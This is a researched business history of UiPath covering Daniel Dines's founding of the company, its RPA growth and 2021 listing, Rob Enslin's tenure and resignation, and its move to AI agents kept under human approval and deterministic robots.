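# UiPath under Daniel Dines and Rob Enslin, and its turn to AI agents

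## How Daniel Dines built UiPath, 2005 to 2022

UiPath sells software for automating office work. Daniel Dines and Marius Tîrcă founded it in Bucharest, Romania, in 2005. It is now based in New York and trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Its first successful product was robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows a fixed script to carry out steps in other programs, as a person at a screen would. Since 2024 the company has been adding AI agents, which run on language models, to its RPA product. Dines has been chief executive for most of the company's life and controls a large majority of its shareholder votes.

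### What a software robot does

A clerk in an accounts department opens an email from a supplier, reads the supplier's name, invoice number and amount off the attached invoice, types each into its own field in the accounting program and saves the entry. In *UiPath CEO Dines Says Company ‘Survival’ Hinges On AI Success*, an interview for the trade publication CRN, Dines gave nearly the same job as his example of work that rules can describe completely. The job requires no judgement, so a developer can write down the steps in advance.

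A software robot is one such scripted automation, and it does the same thing on every run. To build one for the invoices, the developer can use software to record each click and keystroke as a person does the job once, or can draw the steps as a flowchart in a design program. The script also has to find each item it uses on the screen. Most programs give every button and field an internal name, which the robot can search for. If there is no name, it can search the image of the screen for the right wording or shape, a technique known as computer vision. Once the script works, someone can schedule it to run every fifteen minutes, for example, and the robot goes through the inbox with nobody watching.

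The robots appeal to large companies because they work with the programs a company already has. Software usually exchanges data through an application programming interface (API), a channel that a program's makers provide for other programs, but many old office systems lack one. A robot uses the same screens as a clerk. In a post that UiPath published on the day of its stock market listing, Dines compared this with self-driving cars, which use existing roads. UiPath's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2021), the preliminary prospectus for that listing, lists the robots' tasks, which are mostly routine: logging into applications, extracting information from documents, moving folders, filling in forms and updating databases.

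Working through the screen also makes a robot fragile. Suppose an update to the accounting program renames the "Amount" field "Net amount", or adds a box asking the user to confirm the currency. A clerk would adjust in a second or two. The robot looks for a field that no longer exists and stops or, worse, types the figure in the wrong place. Luciana Lixandru, an early investor in UiPath, describes the commercial side of this problem in *UiPath ft. Daniel Dines*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode on the company's history. When robots break, people have to fix them, which creates new work for customers who bought the robots to reduce it.

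Dines told CRN that the action a robot takes is "always 100 percent accurate and precise". That is fair for a robot repeating tested steps on an unchanged screen. Such software is deterministic, meaning it follows the same path every time under the same conditions, so a developer can test its behaviour beforehand. If the screen is redesigned, those tests may no longer apply. Dines also estimated that for every dollar customers spend on an RPA licence, they spend another four or five on consulting firms to install the robots.

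Some office work cannot be reduced to rules. Dines gives the example of making a recommendation on a loan, where the criteria are hard to write down and may change. For such work the company now offers AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that receive a goal, plan their own steps and use tools to reach it. In the loan case, an agent might use a robot to fetch the applicant's credit score, then weigh that score against the rest of the file. This flexibility also means that an agent may handle the same request differently on two occasions, and Dines concedes that this makes agents very difficult to test.

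### From DeskOver to UiPath

Dines went to work for Microsoft in Seattle in 2001, then returned to Romania, where he and Tîrcă started the company under the name DeskOver. It operated from a small flat and made its money from consulting and outsourced programming. Its own products were libraries, ready-made pieces of code that other programmers could build into their software. One library could read the text on the screen of any application. The libraries were also used to fill in user names and passwords automatically, at a time when web browsers did not remember them. Dines told Sequoia Capital that the team made things it liked as developers, with no real business vision behind them. Few people bought the libraries for about eight years.

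In 2012 Dines received an email asking for a demonstration of DeskOver. The sender used a personal address and mentioned no business, and Dines almost ignored it. The sender was a manager at an outsourcing firm in Chennai, India, which did clerical work for other companies. The manager wanted to compare DeskOver with software from Blue Prism, a British company that already sold RPA. Dines says he had never heard of Blue Prism or RPA and looked them up during the conversation. He thinks the manager mainly wanted leverage over Blue Prism.

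DeskOver sent three of its best people to Chennai for three months, at cost. They spent the days automating the firm's processes. When something failed, they wrote the fix or the missing feature at the hotel and brought a new version to the office in the morning. After they returned, the company left its old market and moved into RPA. Dines says the move carried no risk because DeskOver was going to fail in its small market anyway. The company released an RPA product, UiPath Studio, in 2013 and renamed itself UiPath after the product in 2015.

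The eight slow years were useful because a robot that works through the screen needs the kind of screen-reading code that DeskOver had been writing. Sequoia Capital's *UiPath IPO*, a short article from the time of the listing, makes this point and draws a lesson about never giving up. Sequoia has been a shareholder since 2018 and has reason to tell the story that way. Luck may have mattered at least as much as persistence, since a customer in India saw what the product was for before its makers did.

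UiPath's sales were still tiny in 2016, when it held its first conference, in London, for about a hundred people. Dines recalled on stage ten years later that the company then had a few dozen customers and around $3 million to $4 million in ARR, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'LLMs don't learn': Dines launches UiPath Cartographer*. ARR is UiPath's abbreviation for "annualized renewal run-rate". UiPath's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, defines it as the amount invoiced for subscriptions, maintenance and support, converted to a yearly rate and assuming that no customer will buy more or less. It excludes perpetual licences and professional services. A customer who pays $100,000 a year under a three-year subscription therefore adds $100,000 to ARR, whatever UiPath books as revenue in a given quarter. UiPath warns in the filing against reading ARR as a forecast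 of revenue.

### Growth and its cost

ARR reached $5 million at the end of 2016 and was on course for $30 million or more a year later. The venture capital firm Accel, where Lixandru then worked, led a $30 million investment. At the board meeting on the 2018 budget, Lixandru said $70 million would be a very good result, but Dines asked for $200 million. He estimated the largest competitor at $70 million to $80 million and expected it to reach about $100 million the following year. He also believed customers new to RPA would buy from whichever company was clearly the largest, so UiPath had to become twice the size of anyone else while no company yet held that position. He called his plan the Genghis Khan strategy, after a biography he had been reading. UiPath would enter many countries at once, including the United States and Japan, see where it sold well, and put more money there.

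The company came close to the target, as these figures show.

| Date | ARR | Growth on the year before | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | $5 million | | Dines, to Sequoia Capital |
| End of 2017 | $35 million | sevenfold | Lixandru, to Sequoia Capital |
| End of 2018 | $170 million | nearly fivefold | Lixandru, to Sequoia Capital |
| January 2020 | $351.4 million | about double | UiPath |
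| January 2021 | $580.4 million | 65% | UiPath |

The first three rows are recollections, and the people on the podcast don't always make clear whether they mean ARR or revenue. The podcast's presenter gives "nearly $200 million" for 2018. The last two rows come from the prospectus.

UiPath moved its head office to New York in 2017 to be nearer its international customers, and later opened 30 offices in 16 countries. Its staff grew from between 100 and 150 people to about 3,000 in a couple of years. Brandon Deer, the company's chief strategy officer, recalls that people had poorly defined roles and that the company made big promises to big customers. UiPath had planned to use up $150 million in cash in 2019 but used $400 million. The prospectus supports this account, reporting free cash flow of minus $380.4 million for fiscal 2020, which ended on 31 January 2020. The net loss that year was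 $519.9 million on revenue of $336.2 million. UiPath dismissed 10% of its employees.

The following year, revenue rose 81% to $607.6 million, the net loss shrank to $92.4 million, and free cash flow turned slightly positive. The pandemic led retailers and hotels to spend less on automation and hospitals and governments to spend more, according to Pressman (2021) in *Hot software startup UiPath erases the bad taste of a lower IPO*. Dines told Pressman that automatic registration at a Cleveland Clinic drive-up testing centre cut the average wait from three minutes to 50 seconds.

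Most of that year's growth came from customers UiPath already had. According to the prospectus, the company's net retention rate was 145%, meaning customers from a year earlier were paying 45% more in total, after subtracting those who had left or cut back. On the ARR figures above, that is about $158 million of the year's $229 million increase. The number of customers also rose from 6,009 to 7,968, but the new ones mostly started small, and the business depended on companies trying a few robots and then buying many more.

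### The listing of April 2021 and Dines's votes

UiPath's shares began trading in New York on 21 April 2021. Two days earlier, the company had expected to sell them at between $52 and $54. The final offering price was $56, which valued UiPath at $31 billion, a little less than the $35 billion valuation from its last private fundraising. The shares closed at $69 on the first day, valuing the company at more than $38 billion, about 63 times its revenue for the previous year.

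More than half of the money raised went to existing shareholders, although Pressman described the $1.3 billion raised as money for the company's growth. The closing statement from UiPath (2021) lists 27,474,393 shares sold, including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. At $56 each, that comes to about $1.54 billion. UiPath sold only 13 million of those shares, for about $728 million before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest.

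Dines kept control of UiPath after the listing. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry 35. Dines and entities under his control held all of the Class B shares, and according to the prospectus, he was expected to have about 88.1% of the votes once the offering was complete. By the end of 2025 that had fallen only slightly, to 84.2%, according to UiPath's *SCHEDULE 13G/A*, an ownership filing. His holding was then equal to 19.2% of the Class A shares, counting his own Class B shares as converted.

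Selling a few shares has little effect on Dines's control. In May 2026 UiPath disclosed a plan under which a Dines company could sell up to 2,975,000 Class A shares by mid-October, less than 5% of his holdings, and said he would remain a controlling shareholder. Class B shares, which carry extra votes, turn into Class A shares if their number drops below a fifth of what it was at the listing, and in certain other circumstances. Until then Dines alone can decide who sits on the board, which appoints the chief executive. He can therefore step aside as chief executive and later return, and other shareholders could not force him out or keep a successor in place against his wishes.

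The shares kept rising for some weeks after the listing, and a later prospectus from UiPath (2021) lists a price of $76 on 8 June. But a company valued at 60 times its revenue has to keep growing very fast to be worth that much, and UiPath's growth rate had fallen every year since 2017. Some slowdown was inevitable, since no company grows sevenfold in a year from a base of $350 million. Net retention had also slipped, from 153% to 145%, in the year before the listing. Investors were already becoming less keen on software companies, too. The day before UiPath began trading, shares in the database company Snowflake were 28% below their February peak.

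Growth slowed further over the next year, and by the spring of 2022 UiPath's shares had fallen well below their IPO price of $56. That spring, the company brought in Rob Enslin as a second chief executive alongside Dines. The shares were still below the IPO price in late May 2024, at $18 (Ernst, 2024, *CEO's resignation sparks dive in UiPath share price*).

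## Two chief executives, then one, then the founder again, 2022 to 2024

UiPath announced on 27 April 2022 that Rob Enslin would become co-chief executive on 16 May. Enslin had worked in sales and operations for 27 years at SAP, the German business software company, finishing as president of its cloud business and a member of its executive board. He then spent three years as president of cloud sales at Google Cloud, where the sales organisation tripled in size, according to UiPath's announcement (2022).

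Dines said he was bringing in a partner to "scale our operations" so that he could concentrate on culture, vision and products. The company didn't explain in any more detail how the two would divide the job, ChannelE2E (2022) noted, though its reporter thought it a safe bet that Enslin would look after revenue. A month earlier, UiPath had hired Chris Weber from Microsoft as chief business officer, in charge of sales strategy and partners. The company wanted help with selling. It was also still losing money, and had just reported a quarterly net loss of $63.1 million on revenue of $289.7 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *UiPath appoints Google Cloud sales leader Robert Enslin as co-CEO* (2022).

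### What Enslin changed

UiPath's board approved a 5% cut to the workforce on 24 June 2022 and a further 6% cut on 10 November. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual report, UiPath (2026) says the cuts were meant to simplify its sales approach and make its salespeople more productive.

Between the two rounds, on 27 September, UiPath presented a new sales strategy to investors. The fullest description is in *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (Shikowitz and McCall, 2024), which opened a shareholder lawsuit against the company. Shikowitz and McCall were the plaintiff's lawyers and had a strong incentive to make the strategy look bad, but they quote at length from UiPath's calls with investors.

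Customers had been choosing products individually. To encourage them to buy more than one, UiPath now sold access to a set of products for one price, in several tiers. It divided customers into three groups by size and assigned more of its salespeople to the largest customers. Weber also said the company would concentrate on banking, financial services, health care, manufacturing and the public sector.

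UiPath wanted its salespeople to spend more time with customers' top executives and gave them a tool called NorthStar for those meetings. The tool used outside data, including some from the consulting firm McKinsey, to estimate how much of the work in a given industry and department a company could automate. A salesperson visiting a bank could then bring an estimate of what automation might be worth to the bank and a plan for achieving it.

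Enslin said in November 2023 that this work had also raised UiPath's profile with its partners, the consulting firms that install its software. But six months later Dines told analysts that the company still had "a lot to do" on partnerships.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, half a year after Enslin's arrival, and Enslin came to describe generative AI as a help to sales. He argued that companies wanted to use AI and needed UiPath's platform to get results from it. On a call in November 2023, he said all the talk about AI gave UiPath "meaningful conversations with customers". He credited much of the extra business from existing customers to what the company called its growth products, including intelligent document processing, which uses AI to read documents and organise the information in them. Dines agreed on the same call, saying that customers had hesitated over AI for a while and then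 realised they needed an automation platform to use it.

For two quarters the results seemed to support them. On 30 November 2023 UiPath reported quarterly revenue of $326 million, up 24%, and the shares rose nearly 27% in a day, to $25.04. An analyst at Macquarie called the results a successful turnaround. On 13 March 2024 UiPath reported record quarterly revenue of $405 million, up 31%, and its first profitable quarter as a public company under standard accounting rules. Enslin told analysts there was "no doubt" that the company was executing better.

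### The handover to Enslin

UiPath announced on 10 July 2023 that Dines would step down as co-chief executive on 31 January 2024 and become chief innovation officer. He remained executive chairman. Enslin became the sole chief executive on 1 February 2024 and joined the board the same day.

In *The Work That Remains*, a book about AI and office work, Dines (2026) recalls 2023 as "a searching season". He writes that, a few months after ChatGPT arrived, he had handed the running of the company to someone else and stepped back to ask what his life was for. That would be the first half of 2023, when he was still officially co-chief executive and UiPath had not yet announced any change. Either he gave up the daily work well before he gave up the title, or his dates are imprecise. In May 2024, however, he told analysts he had spent the previous year immersed in products and engineering.

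### 29 May 2024

Enslin ran UiPath alone for four months. He told the company on 23 May 2024 that he was resigning as chief executive and as a director, according to a regulatory filing quoted by exechange (2024), a publication that follows executive departures. UiPath announced the resignation on 29 May, after the stock market closed, together with its results for the quarter to 30 April. Dines led the call with analysts that evening, and Enslin did not take part. The resignation took effect on 1 June, when Dines became chief executive again. Enslin stayed on as an adviser during the transition.

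The quarter itself was only a little disappointing. Revenue rose 16% to $335 million, slightly more than analysts expected, and ARR rose 21% to $1.508 billion, slightly less than they expected. The net loss was $28.7 million. UiPath had 288 customers paying more than $1 million a year, the same as three months earlier.

The forecast was much worse. UiPath had given investors its expectations for fiscal 2025, the year to January 2025, only eleven weeks earlier.

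| Fiscal 2025 forecast | 13 March 2024 | 29 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.555–1.560 billion | $1.405–1.410 billion |
| Revenue growth | 19.1% | 7.6% |
| Adjusted operating income | about $295 million | $145 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 18.9% | 10.3% |

The growth rates and margins come from the investment bank William Blair, as reported in CRN's *UiPath CEO Resigns* (2024). The adjusted figures leave out some costs, mainly the shares UiPath gives employees as pay.

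Ashim Gupta, the chief financial officer, blamed part of the cut on the timing and length of contracts. A software company can often book much of the revenue from a multi-year licence when the licence begins. If a customer signs for one year instead of three, revenue drops at once but ARR, a yearly figure, stays the same. ARR is therefore a better guide to demand here. UiPath still expected ARR to grow by 13.6% over the year, nearly twice as fast as revenue. But analysts had expected 18%, so contract length can't explain all of the cut.

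Dines gave several other reasons on the call. After a healthy start to the quarter, business had slowed in March and April. Mid-sized customers were short of money, and some large customers had bought less than planned or put off buying. He also blamed the company for handling large contracts inconsistently and for making changes to sales pay that it now had to correct. Its investments in growth, he said, had "fallen short of our expectations" and made it slower to respond to customers.

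Some of this was plainly about Enslin's strategy. Dines said that pitching to top executives was good in itself, but that UiPath now had to look after the department heads who had traditionally been its customers. He had also changed his mind about AI's effect on sales. He said AI was creating "a little bit of confusion" because customers were still working out which tasks to give to AI and which to UiPath's software.

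The shares fell 34% the next day, from $18.30 to $12.07. They had already lost nearly 30% on the evening of the announcement, according to Analytics India Magazine's *UiPath Stock Plunges Nearly 30% as CEO Rob Enslin Abruptly Resigns* (2024).

### Why Enslin left

Enslin wrote on LinkedIn that he was resigning "for personal reasons". Dines used the same words on the call and said the two were on good terms. The press release from UiPath (2024) gives no reason, but the regulatory filing states that the resignation did not result from any disagreement with the company. American companies must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the business is run, so the statement is some evidence that there was no such disagreement, though it would also be true if Enslin and the board had agreed that he should go.

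Many analysts assumed that Enslin had lost his job because of weak growth. Bank of America called the change "abrupt" and said it raised further questions about growth. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *UiPath CEO Enslin resigns as company cuts Q2 outlook* (2024), wrote that the board had turned on a chief executive it had installed two years before. He found it odd that the board had not wanted Dines to lead the company in 2022 but wanted him in 2024. But Dines controlled a large majority of the votes throughout, so the board could hardly have pushed him aside in 2022. If anyone forced Enslin out in 2024, Dines must at least have accepted it.

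UiPath's figures for Enslin's two years are better than one would expect from its share price. When the company announced his appointment, it published a forecast for the quarter ending 30 April 2022. His last full quarter ended on 30 April 2024.

| | Quarter to April 2022 (forecast) | Quarter to April 2024 (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $223–225 million | $335 million |
| ARR at the end of the quarter | $960–965 million | $1.508 billion |
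| Adjusted operating result | loss of $25–30 million | profit of $50 million |

Over Enslin's two years, UiPath's revenue grew by about half, its annual recurring revenue (ARR) grew by a little more, and its adjusted operating loss became a profit. But ARR growth slowed from roughly 50% a year in the fifteen months before his appointment to an average of about 25% during his tenure, and by the end it was 21% and falling. UiPath's growth had been slowing since 2017, however, and no successor to Dines was likely to reverse that.

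It is also unclear how much of the bad spring was Enslin's doing. Andy Thurai, also of Constellation Research, thought that companies without enough money for AI were taking it from their RPA budgets. If he was right, a better sales plan would not have solved that problem. The two banks that downgraded the shares put more weight on sales incentives. Bank of America said that a change in incentives that quarter had caused part of the slowdown in multi-year deals, while William Blair said that UiPath had been rewarding salespeople for longer contracts, which became harder to sell as the economy worsened.

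Enslin gave notice more than three weeks after the quarter ended, so he almost certainly knew how poor the outlook was. That fits the analysts' view, but people also resign for personal reasons in bad quarters. Nothing that he, Dines or the company has published shows whether he would have stayed if the quarter had gone well.

### Job cuts, a lawsuit and a new job for Enslin

On 8 July 2024, five weeks after Dines's return, the board approved another round of job cuts, affecting about 420 people, or 10% of UiPath's workforce. The shares fell 7% on the day UiPath disclosed the plan, which left them down by more than half since the start of the year, according to NBC New York.

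UiPath said the cuts would fall particularly on operational and corporate functions, and it wanted to focus research and development on AI. The restructuring cost about $29 million over two years, mostly in payments to departing employees. Nearly $18 million of that was in sales and marketing, which Enslin had reorganised. UiPath finished the cuts in the summer of 2025.

On 20 June 2024 a shareholder, Zack Steiner, sued UiPath, Dines, Enslin and Gupta in federal court in New York (No. 1:24-cv-04702). Steiner had bought 8,103 shares at $18.37 on 29 May, the day of the announcement. He sued on behalf of everyone who had bought UiPath's securities between 1 December 2023 and 29 May 2024.

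The complaint accuses the executives of misleading investors about the new sales strategy and the AI products. In November and March, they had said both were working. In May, Dines admitted to inconsistent execution, disappointing investments and confused customers. Shikowitz and McCall argue that the strategy had already failed when the executives praised it, and that the executives knew this or recklessly ignored it.

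Most of the complaint's evidence is the contrast between the two sets of statements, which is weak evidence of fraud because a strategy that looks good in March can look bad by May. The timing is still awkward for UiPath, since it issued its optimistic forecast on 13 March and Dines later said that business had slowed in March and April.

Judge John P. Cronan dismissed an amended version of the complaint in full on 23 July 2025. The plaintiffs filed another version in September, which attributes the allegedly misleading statements to Enslin and Gupta, and the defendants asked him to dismiss that on 27 October. Both sides have submitted their arguments and a decision is pending, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, a law firm that represents investors. UiPath has set aside no money for the case because it does not consider a loss probable. A separate class action, filed in 2023, concerns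 statements from 2021 and 2022, before the new strategy. The court dismissed it in October 2025, and the plaintiff has appealed.

Enslin took another senior post less than six months after leaving the chief executive's job at UiPath. On 26 November 2024 Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, named him president and chief commercial officer, a new position (Workday, 2024). He is responsible for revenue growth, sales, partnerships and customer experience, much the same work UiPath had hired him to do.

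## The move from software robots to AI agents, 2024 to 2026

When Dines returned as chief executive in June 2024, customers were unsure which jobs to give to AI and which to UiPath's robots. Language models threatened the robots in two ways. A model that can read a screen can work out where to click without a script, and may keep working when a field's name changes. Models can also write code, so a company that once paid for RPA software and consultants to install it might instead have a model write a small program for the same job. Dines told CRN that UiPath's survival depended on succeeding with AI.

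Dines chose to keep the robots and sell agents alongside them. UiPath calls the combination agentic automation, in which AI agents, software robots and people share the work in one managed process. The company would also sell orchestration software, which decides which step comes next, who or what does it, and when its result becomes official. Dines expected AI models to become interchangeable, and argued that the value would then move to orchestration.

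### The new products

UiPath announced agentic automation in 2024, opened a private preview in January 2025 and launched the platform on 30 April 2025. Dines called the launch the company's "second act". The main new product was Maestro, an orchestration tool that companies use to model a process from start to finish, assign each step to an agent, a robot or a person, and monitor how well the process runs.

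The platform also included Agent Builder, for making agents with little or no programming, and a tool for reading complicated documents such as loan files. UI Agent, which was still in private preview, takes an instruction in plain language, plans the steps and works through the screens itself. It could replace some of UiPath's own robots.

Raghu Malpani, the chief technology officer, said at the launch that UiPath was aiming for agents to be at least 95% accurate. At 95%, an agent would get one case in 20 wrong. That may be good enough for a first draft, but no finance department would accept it for payments, which is the practical reason for keeping people and robots in the process.

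In May 2026 UiPath opened its platform to coding agents, which are AI agents that write and test software. The first two were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An employee describes an automation in ordinary language and the coding agent builds it. UiPath's platform then runs it, stores the passwords it needs, controls who may use it and keeps a record for auditors. UiPath could therefore be paid for running automations even if other companies' models wrote them.

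Cartographer followed on 23 September 2026, at the company's annual conference in Las Vegas. It interviews staff and drafts a description of how they do their work. Dines calls such a description "the map" and the deterministic software that carries out approved actions "the rails". Constantin reported that Dines told the conference nobody would succeed with trustworthy autonomous AI without this "manual".

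In *The Work That Remains*, Dines gives examples of what the interviews have to uncover. A "blocked vendor" may be a supplier under compliance review at one company and a supplier in a payment dispute at another. One supplier expects a phone call where others get an email. An experienced clerk knows these things, but often nobody has written them down. The clerk may also be wrong about some of them, so Dines wants the people who do the work to correct the draft and a named person, whose job title in the book is "cartographer", to keep it up to date.

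Cartographer could also make automation cheaper to install. Customers have been spending several times as much on consultants as on RPA licences, and part of the consultants' job is finding out how a process really works. If Cartographer can do that and a coding agent can write the script, customers would avoid much of the consulting expense, some of which goes to firms that UiPath relies on as partners.

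### An invoice that does not match

The book's main example is an invoice that does not match its purchase order, the record of what a company agreed to buy and at what price. If the order is for 100 chairs at $200 each and the supplier's invoice charges $212 each, the accounting program compares the two, detects the $1,200 difference and holds the payment.

The failed match starts the process automatically. The orchestration software opens a case and assigns it to an agent, which fetches the order and finds that the quantity matches but the price does not. The agent then reads the contract's pricing clause, searches old emails with the supplier and checks similar cases. It might find that the contract allows a 6% price rise from July. It drafts a correction to the order, a message to the buyer who placed it, and a note of anything it could not resolve.

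Up to this point, the agent is only allowed to read and draft. It has its own account and permissions, and the system logs each search. If it misreads the contract, the company gets a bad draft, but its records don't change.

The draft goes to an employee in accounts, along with the evidence, the rules the agent checked and the exact change that would follow. She can approve, edit, reject or escalate it, and she gives her reason. She may know something the agent could not find, such as a promise the supplier made by phone to hold the old price. The system stores her reason with the case so the next agent or reviewer can use it.

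Her approval goes to the orchestration software, which starts a software robot and passes it the values she approved. The robot posts the new price, writes a log entry and notifies the buyer. It cannot set a different price, and the agent cannot change anything at this stage because no language model runs between her decision and the posting.

This design prevents a model from inventing or altering a figure while entering it. A robot will still post a wrong correction exactly as instructed, so much depends on the employee who reviews it. Dines expects people who receive too many proposals to start clicking "approve" without reading them. He would ask for approval only for steps with real consequences, insist on a full review of anything irreversible, and measure how long reviewers take and how often they make changes. Those measurements can reveal careless reviewing only after some of it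 has happened.

### Why settled steps run without a model

Dines calls the robot's part "tokenless automation", meaning that it runs without using a language model, even if a model helped to build it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and their developers usually charge by the token.

He gives the example of a supplier's statement in a format the company has never seen. An agent is useful the first time because it can work out what each column means, try an interpretation and check the result. By the fiftieth statement the format is familiar, so the company can have a model write a script for it and let a robot run the script from then on.

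Suppose a step like this runs 10,000 times a day. At one cent per model call, it would cost $36,500 a year. If the model made a mistake once in a thousand runs, it would produce ten wrong entries a day, each possibly wrong in a different way. A faulty script makes the same mistake every time, which is easier to find and fix.

The cost argument for using robots will weaken if models get cheaper, and robots cost money too. Predictability is a better reason to use them. Robots still break when a screen or document changes, but Dines says an agent can now diagnose the failure and repair the script so the robot can resume. If that works reliably, language models will have fixed the worst fault in UiPath's original product.

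He also expects the number of robots to grow as scripts become cheaper to write. He writes that a process a regional team in Belgium runs twice a week was never worth a month of a developer's time, but may be worth a few days. He thinks most office work that could be automated is made up of small, scattered processes like this one. UiPath's hopes of faster growth depend heavily on whether he is right and whether customers run these small automations on its platform.

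### Sales and profits since Dines's return

UiPath's growth slowed sharply after the spring of 2024 and has since levelled off.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on the year before | ARR | Growth on the year before | Adjusted operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $335 million | 16% | $1.508 billion | 21% | $50 million |
| October 2025 | $411 million | 16% | $1.782 billion | 11% | $88 million |
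| July 2026 | $410 million | 13% | $1.938 billion | 12% | $89 million |
| October 2026 | $461 million | 12% | $1.998 billion | 12% | $133 million |

The October 2025 figures come from UiPath. The July 2026 figures come from secwatch.observer's *UiPath Q2 FY27* (2026), which summarizes a regulatory filing, and the latest come from Dina's *UiPath expects to pass $2B in annual recurring revenue next quarter* (2026).

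Profit has improved much more than growth. UiPath reported its first full year of profit under standard accounting rules in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, with operating income of $57 million on revenue of $1.611 billion. In the quarter to October 2026, operating income under the same rules was $80 million, up from $13 million a year earlier.

Lower costs explain part of this. Revenue in the October quarter was $50 million higher than a year before, while costs were about $17 million lower. In the July quarter, UiPath made an operating profit of $31.6 million, compared with a loss of $20.2 million a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *UiPath Q2 2027* (2026) attributes the change to lower spending on share-based pay and on research and development. The profits show that UiPath is better run than it was, but they are poor evidence of demand for agents.

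Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a better guide. It rose by $216 million in the year to October 2026, compared with $186 million in fiscal 2026. Net retention was 108%, so existing customers account for roughly $143 million of the increase and new customers for the rest. Existing customers are increasing their spending far more slowly than in January 2021, when net retention was 145%.

UiPath's published figures on agent use are hard to interpret. At the launch in April 2025, the company reported thousands of agents and more than 75,000 runs since January. A robot that checks an inbox every fifteen minutes makes about 35,000 runs a year, so all those agents together had made about as many runs as two such robots make in a year. Most customers were presumably still experimenting. In September 2026, Dines told analysts that 18 of the quarter's 20 largest deals "included AI". That suggests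 big customers want AI in the package, but a deal counts however little of its value comes from AI, and "AI" can cover more than agents.

### The forecast cut of December 2026

UiPath reported its July quarter on 3 September 2026. Revenue beat analysts' expectations, but the shares fell 16.4% the next day. Management said customers were taking longer to decide while they worked out how to combine deterministic and AI-driven automation, according to StockStory's *Why UiPath (PATH) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). Dines had described much the same confusion in May 2024, and it was still delaying sales two years later, after UiPath had released several products.

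The company forecast in September that ARR would reach $2.065 billion to $2.070 billion by 31 January 2027. On 3 December it cut that forecast by $20 million, to between $2.045 billion and $2.050 billion.

This is only 1% of ARR, but it all falls in one quarter. UiPath had slightly beaten its ARR forecast for October. Its September forecasts implied that it would add about $73 million of ARR in the three months to January, and its December forecast implied about $50 million, nearly a third less. UiPath also expected revenue of $502 million to $507 million for the quarter, which would be growth of only about 5%, working back from its figures for fiscal 2026. Analysts had forecast more, according to EconoTimes' *UiPath Reports Fiscal Q3 Results Above Expectations, Q4 Revenue Outlook Below Views* (2026).

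Hitesh Ramani, the chief financial officer, cited currency movements since September and an "increasingly dynamic" economy. When the dollar rises, a contract in euros or yen is worth fewer dollars, so ARR falls even though the customer pays the same. If a third of UiPath's ARR were in other currencies, a 3% rise in the dollar would account for the whole $20 million. A weaker economy would be worse news, because it would mean lost or postponed sales. Ramani did not quantify either effect in the statement Dina reported.

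UiPath's shares fell 11.2% in after-hours trading, according to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Perle UiPath bricht ein* (2026), whose headline put them at 13 times earnings. *UiPath-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, reported a 4% fall on Friday 4 December, after an 8% drop over the previous five trading days.

### Whether agents will help UiPath or its rivals

The case for a revival is that ARR growth stopped falling after agents went on sale and has since risen from 11% to 12%. Large customers are buying AI from UiPath, and existing customers are still spending more each year. If models were simply replacing robots, net retention would probably have dropped below 100%, but it has not.

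But one percentage point is a small gain for a product that Dines presents as a new beginning for the company, and the December forecast suggests the gain may not last. Net retention also fell from 109% to 108% between July and October. Agents may have kept customers who would otherwise have left, but the published totals don't show this.

Model developers are one group that could take UiPath's market. Anthropic and OpenAI already supply the coding agents that build automations on UiPath's platform. Dines points out that Anthropic surrounded Claude Code with permissions, checkpoints and human review. Anthropic has therefore already built some of the controls UiPath sells. It built them for programming, where tests quickly show whether the work is right, but it could extend them to invoice processing.

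Large software vendors such as SAP and Workday have a different advantage, because they already hold their customers' orders, invoices and staff records and can put an agent inside their own programs, where it doesn't need to work through the screen. Microsoft also sells its own RPA product, Power Automate. An example in Dines's book shows how a vendor might build an agent into its own software. Ramp, which sells expense management software, runs an agent that checks every transaction against a customer's expense policy, then approves it, rejects it or passes it to a person. Early users reportedly cut manual review by about 85%. Dines cites Ramp as evidence that his design works, but he doesn't mention UiPath playing any part in it.

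Management replies that customers will want a neutral supplier. One department may use Claude Code and another Codex, and both may switch to something better next year. UiPath argues that its orchestration stays in place through such changes, keeping automations running and maintaining the records that auditors want, so each new model makes the platform more valuable. The company has also partnered with several possible rivals. Its platform works with agent software from Microsoft and Anthropic, and in the autumn of 2026 the company agreed a two-way integration with Snowflake and joined a Google Cloud health care programme.

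This reply is convincing for a bank or hospital with dozens of old systems from different makers. An agent inside SAP's software is little help with a process that also runs through an insurer's website and a 30-year-old database, and these customers have good reason to avoid depending on one model developer. The reply is much less convincing for a younger company that does most of its work in two or three modern programs.

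Dines's own advice could also make UiPath easier to replace. He tells companies to rent their models but own the map, and to make sure they can take it elsewhere. He adds that linked pages in plain language are enough for the map. A customer who does this can easily change model suppliers, but could also take the map to another orchestration vendor. UiPath would then have to keep the business by being better or cheaper.

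### Who runs UiPath now

Dines changed his management team on 3 September 2026, the day UiPath reported its July-quarter results. He promoted Ramani to chief financial officer, a job Ashim Gupta had held while also running operations. Gupta remained chief operating officer. Brad Brubaker became chief legal and administrative officer, and Yazdi Bagli joined the board. The leadership of sales and delivery also changed.

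The share awards announced that day suggest who matters most. Gupta and Malpani each received 1.125 million performance shares, compared with 525,000 for Ramani and 300,000 for Brubaker. A company that Dines controls adopted a plan to sell up to 5 million of its UiPath shares, too few to affect his control of UiPath.

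## What Dines argues about AI agents

Dines published *The Work That Remains* in August 2026 as a download on UiPath's website, and promised a copy to everyone at the company's September conference. He credits Claude and ChatGPT on the cover. His thesis is that AI proposes, humans decide, and automation executes. In the invoice example, the agent proposes, the employee decides, and the robot executes.

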